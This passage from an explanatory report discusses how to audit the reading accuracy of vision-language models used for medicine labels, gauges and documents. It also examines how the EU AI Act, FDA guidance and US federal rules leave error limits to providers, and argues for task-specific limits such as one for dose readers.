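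Much of this does not apply to VLMs. A ballot position is either marked or not, and election officials design the ballot. Medicine labels come in many designs, and a VLM has to read whatever text is on them, so even a test on 10 million clean labels would be weak evidence of how well it reads blurred ones.

A risk-limiting audit protects the outcome of an election, not each vote. Ten misread ballots don't change the result if the winner leads by 10,000 votes, whereas ten misread doses can harm ten people. Officials can correct a wrong result by counting the paper ballots if they have kept them. Nobody can undo a dose once a patient has taken it, and the evidence may be gone too, because the patient may have thrown away the medicine packet and the app may have deleted the photo for privacy.

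Keeping the originals and checking a random sample of them after the laboratory test does carry over. For example, an accounts department that stores its invoices can do this.

### Auditing a model that another company runs

Many reading apps send their images to a model on another company's servers, and that company may change the model without notice. A buyer, a regulator or an independent laboratory could measure the model's error rate by sending it images and scoring the answers, without access to its internals. Such an audit is difficult because the app's developer holds the users' images, the provider controls the model, and privacy rules restrict what either can share.

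Outside testing also can't confirm which version answered, or whether customers will get the same version next month. A buyer can deal with this in the contract, by requiring:

- a dated version that the provider will keep unchanged for a stated period;
- a version identifier with every reading;
- notice before the provider withdraws a version, and enough time with both versions available to test the new one;
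- permission for an independent auditor to test the system and publish the results.

While both versions are available, the buyer can run them on the same images and have people check only the readings that differ. Suppose the versions disagree on 200 of 15,000 doses. The new version is right on 120 of these, the old one on 50 and neither on 30, so the new version makes 70 fewer errors. Errors that both versions make in the same way won't show up in this comparison, so the new version still needs its own test against the error limit.

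Without such a contract, the buyer has to rely on planted images and random checks to notice an update, and these can miss small changes. If an update caused new errors in one reading in 1,000, a set of 300 planted images would have only a 26% chance of including an affected one.

If a provider won't commit to a fixed version of its model, a test result may apply to a version that is no longer in use. A downloadable model avoids this problem, because the buyer can keep the same file on its own machines and let an auditor rerun it. However, the buyer then has to run and secure the model, and may have to accept lower accuracy. Without a fixed version from the provider, an organisation with a strict error limit should run its own model or have people read the critical fields.

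## What do laws and standards require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules for AI in medical devices and federal agencies set a maximum error rate for reading text or instruments. Regulators have set error limits for narrower products, such as ballot scanners and home glucose meters. For vision-language models (VLMs), they mostly let whoever sells or uses the system choose the limit. The EU's accuracy requirements don't apply yet.

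| Rule | Error limit in the rule | What it asks for on accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | "Appropriate" accuracy, thresholds chosen before testing, and a declared level | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | No level of reading accuracy | Applies since August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | None | Test results for the people who will use the device | Draft of January 2025 |
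| FDA guidance on planned changes | None | A description of each change and how the maker will assess it | Final since August 2025, not binding |
| White House memo on high-impact AI in federal agencies | None | Testing that reflects real use | Issued April 2025 |

### Which reading tasks are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. The first is an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party check before sale (Annex I). The second is an AI system whose intended use is listed in Annex III. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers areas including creditworthiness, recruitment, critical infrastructure, migration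 and the administration of justice.

Reading documents is not on the list as such, so the same software can be high-risk in one job and not in another:

- **Invoices.** Paying suppliers is not a listed use, however large the sums.
- **Loan applications.** Assessing a person's creditworthiness is listed. But the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and its recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example.
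- **Identity papers.** Several uses in migration and border control are listed, but the entry on identifying people leaves out the verification of travel documents.
- **Gauges.** Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are listed.
- **Medicine labels.** These come in only if the reader is a medical device that needs a third-party check.

The exemption for procedural tasks matters most for document readers, but it applies only if the system doesn't materially influence the decision. A program that misreads a salary of €3,200 as €2,300 and passes it straight into a credit score has arguably had such an influence. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, and authorities can ask to see it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a listed use out of the high-risk class, according to a Mondaq summary of the draft guidelines.

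What EU law requires of AI models that read gauges depends on a definition that the EU changed in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation does not. A model that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high therefore has a safety function, while one that logs values for the maintenance team may not. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. It could therefore cover the logging model if engineers act on the logged values, because a misread gauge could then cause harm.

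### "Appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare their system's accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify which metrics are relevant or how low an error rate has to be. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

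Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Providers therefore have to commit to a number before seeing the results, which is the first step of a sound audit, but they choose that number themselves.

Providers have just as much freedom in choosing the metric. A model that reads labels can misread a dose as twice the correct amount and still have a very low character error rate, which its provider could truthfully declare. An authority could object that this metric isn't relevant to doses, but it would have to argue this without a standard to cite.

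According to Recital 74, which helps to interpret the article, accuracy should be appropriate to the intended purpose and in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. A system can meet the second test and still fail the first. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench read about half the clocks correctly, so matching it would not have made a system fit for any purpose that depends on the reading.

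### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. According to its recitals, the reasons were late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing.

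A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this to the type and model, so a company can keep selling new units of an unchanged system. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This gives makers of VLM-based readers a reason to avoid redesigns. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a reader's design has changed significantly if the company behind the underlying model replaces that model. On engineering grounds, this should count as a significant change, since the old test results no longer apply.

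Standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a laboratory can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU requested and then published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only one of these standards published by October 2026 covers quality management, which concerns how a company is run and not how often its product misreads.

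The accuracy standard is at an early stage. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a project begun in September 2025 that dealt with accuracy and robustness together. Work on separate documents, part 4 (accuracy) and part 5 (robustness) of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, began in August 2026, just under 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. Even if the standard is finished on time, it may not help much with doses, because StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy part as terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A provider can use such a document to learn how to state an error rate, but it is unlikely to contain one for medicine labels.

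*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed those demands without solving the problem. For reading systems, the trouble seems instead to be that nobody has settled what the Act demands, so it's hard to judge whether the demand is excessive or adequate.

### When a reader is a medical device

In both the EU and the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. EU law covers software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for a disability. It doesn't cover general-purpose software, even if a hospital uses it. A program that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into a class that requires a third-party check, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

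A program that reads blood-pressure displays so that a doctor can adjust treatment is therefore probably a medical device in the EU, while an app that reads any text aloud to blind people probably isn't. The classification of an app sold specifically to read doses to blind patients is less clear, and could depend on how its maker markets it.

US law uses a similar definition but excludes some software, including software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays data from a device. A program that copies a glucose value from a photo of the meter into a patient's file could qualify for this exclusion, but one that uses the value to suggest an insulin dose could not, because it interprets the data.

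A second exclusion covers software that supports clinical decisions. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists its four conditions:

1. The software doesn't process a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device or similar system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for them.

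An app that advises patients fails the third condition, but it is a device only if it also meets the basic definition. The fourth condition is relevant to VLMs because a professional would find it easier to review a value with the relevant part of the photo beside it than with the text alone.

Even when a product that reads images is regulated as a medical device, regulators may not check its accuracy. The US has long had a device category for electronic vision aids, which turn images into sound or touch for blind people. The category is in the lowest risk class, and most of these products reach the market without FDA review.

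### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. It runs to 67 pages and covers a device from development to use, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says makers should show that the device performs well across representative groups of patients and watch for a decline in performance after release. The draft applies to products as different as tumour detection tools and heart monitors, and it sets no general pass mark. The FDA still plans to publish a final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

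The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a maker describe future modifications and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable.

This works for a company that trains its own model, but one that rents a model would struggle to describe another firm's future changes. It would have to secure a fixed version by contract or plan a full retest for every update.

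In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may also have to monitor the underlying model, and that the FDA's paper creates no current obligations.

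The paper proposes scaling the evidence to the clinical significance of the output and the device's autonomy. The autonomy score should depend on whether the user can check the output. A dose reader's autonomy looks low because it only reports a number, but if a blind user can't check that number, nobody will catch a misreading before the user takes the tablet.

### Federal agencies, banks and NIST

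An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use in a way that reflects expected real-world results, then monitor them and provide human oversight. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it can test the model by sending queries and observing the answers. The memo sets no error rate. It also leaves open whether a reading is a "principal basis" when, for instance, software extracts an applicant's income and an official then applies a formula to it.

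Banks have less guidance. US supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks to examine a model's design, monitor it and compare its output with actual outcomes, but it also set no numerical threshold. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI. A bank that uses a VLM to read invoices still has to manage the risk, but it has to design its own test.

A January 2026 draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. A February 2026 NIST report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer of a label reader needs the second figure, which usually has a wider margin of error. Both documents are voluntary, and neither defines a passing score.

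### Assistants with no declared purpose

Many people read medicine labels with general-purpose assistants that aren't sold for that use. Whether medical device law applies depends on a product's intended purpose, so providers can usually avoid it by not advertising the use.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, high-risk uses would count as intended if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the examples and marketing promote it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

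Even if the court agreed, the gap for medicine labels would probably remain. Under the Commission's reading, the high-risk rules cover an assistant only for uses that are already high-risk, and Annex III does not include reading labels. The assistant would have to be covered as a medical device, which again depends on the purpose the provider declared. The duties that already apply to general-purpose models, which Legal 500 lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, don't fill the gap either.

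A smaller company can take on the provider's duties, including the declaration of accuracy, if it turns a general assistant into a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose. The original provider would normally have to help, but according to the law firm Steptoe, it doesn't have to if it has expressly ruled out such a change. The smaller company is then responsible for a model that it can test only from outside.

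Providers' terms make users responsible for checking output. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, told users not to treat output as a sole source of truth and to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. This is reasonable advice for a sighted person holding the packet, but a blind person who opened the app because no one else was there can't follow it. Garg and colleagues' survey shows that many blind people rely on AI alone for medicine labels, so providers can foresee this use whether or not they declare it.

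### Should the law set a number?

A fixed limit would make the rules enforceable. An authority could buy an app, test it and show that it fails, without first debating what "appropriate" means. Buyers could compare products, which they can't do if one company declares character accuracy and another whole-label accuracy. Competitors couldn't undercut honest suppliers by testing less. A small firm may find a strict limit easier to plan for than a vague duty that a court will interpret years later.

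The main argument against a numerical limit is that the harm from a misreading varies by task. A single limit for all reading tasks would be too loose for doses or too strict for restaurant menus. Even in the earlier calculation for one label app, plausible changes to two inputs moved the maximum error rate from 0.001% to 1%. A limit can also keep out a system that is better than the alternative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, warning that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the concern applies here.

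A minimum score on its own is also easy to game, because the result depends on who picks the test photos. Under a legal minimum of 95%, GPT-4.1 would have passed on Garg and colleagues' clear product photos and failed on the faulty ones.

These objections rule out a universal limit, but not a limit for one narrow task. Misreading a dose has broadly similar consequences from one label to the next, and a standard for models that read doses could specify the test photos, error classes, sample size and maximum error rate. General law could require every other provider to declare the unit counted, the upper confidence bound, the coverage and the model version. Articles 9 and 15 already come close to requiring these declarations, so the accuracy standard could add the requirement without new legislation.

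The Omnibus also directs the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for particular products, including medical devices. These standards could set the narrower limits. To justify a limit for dose readers, the committee writing the standard would need to know how often patients catch a wrong dose and how often an uncaught one harms them.
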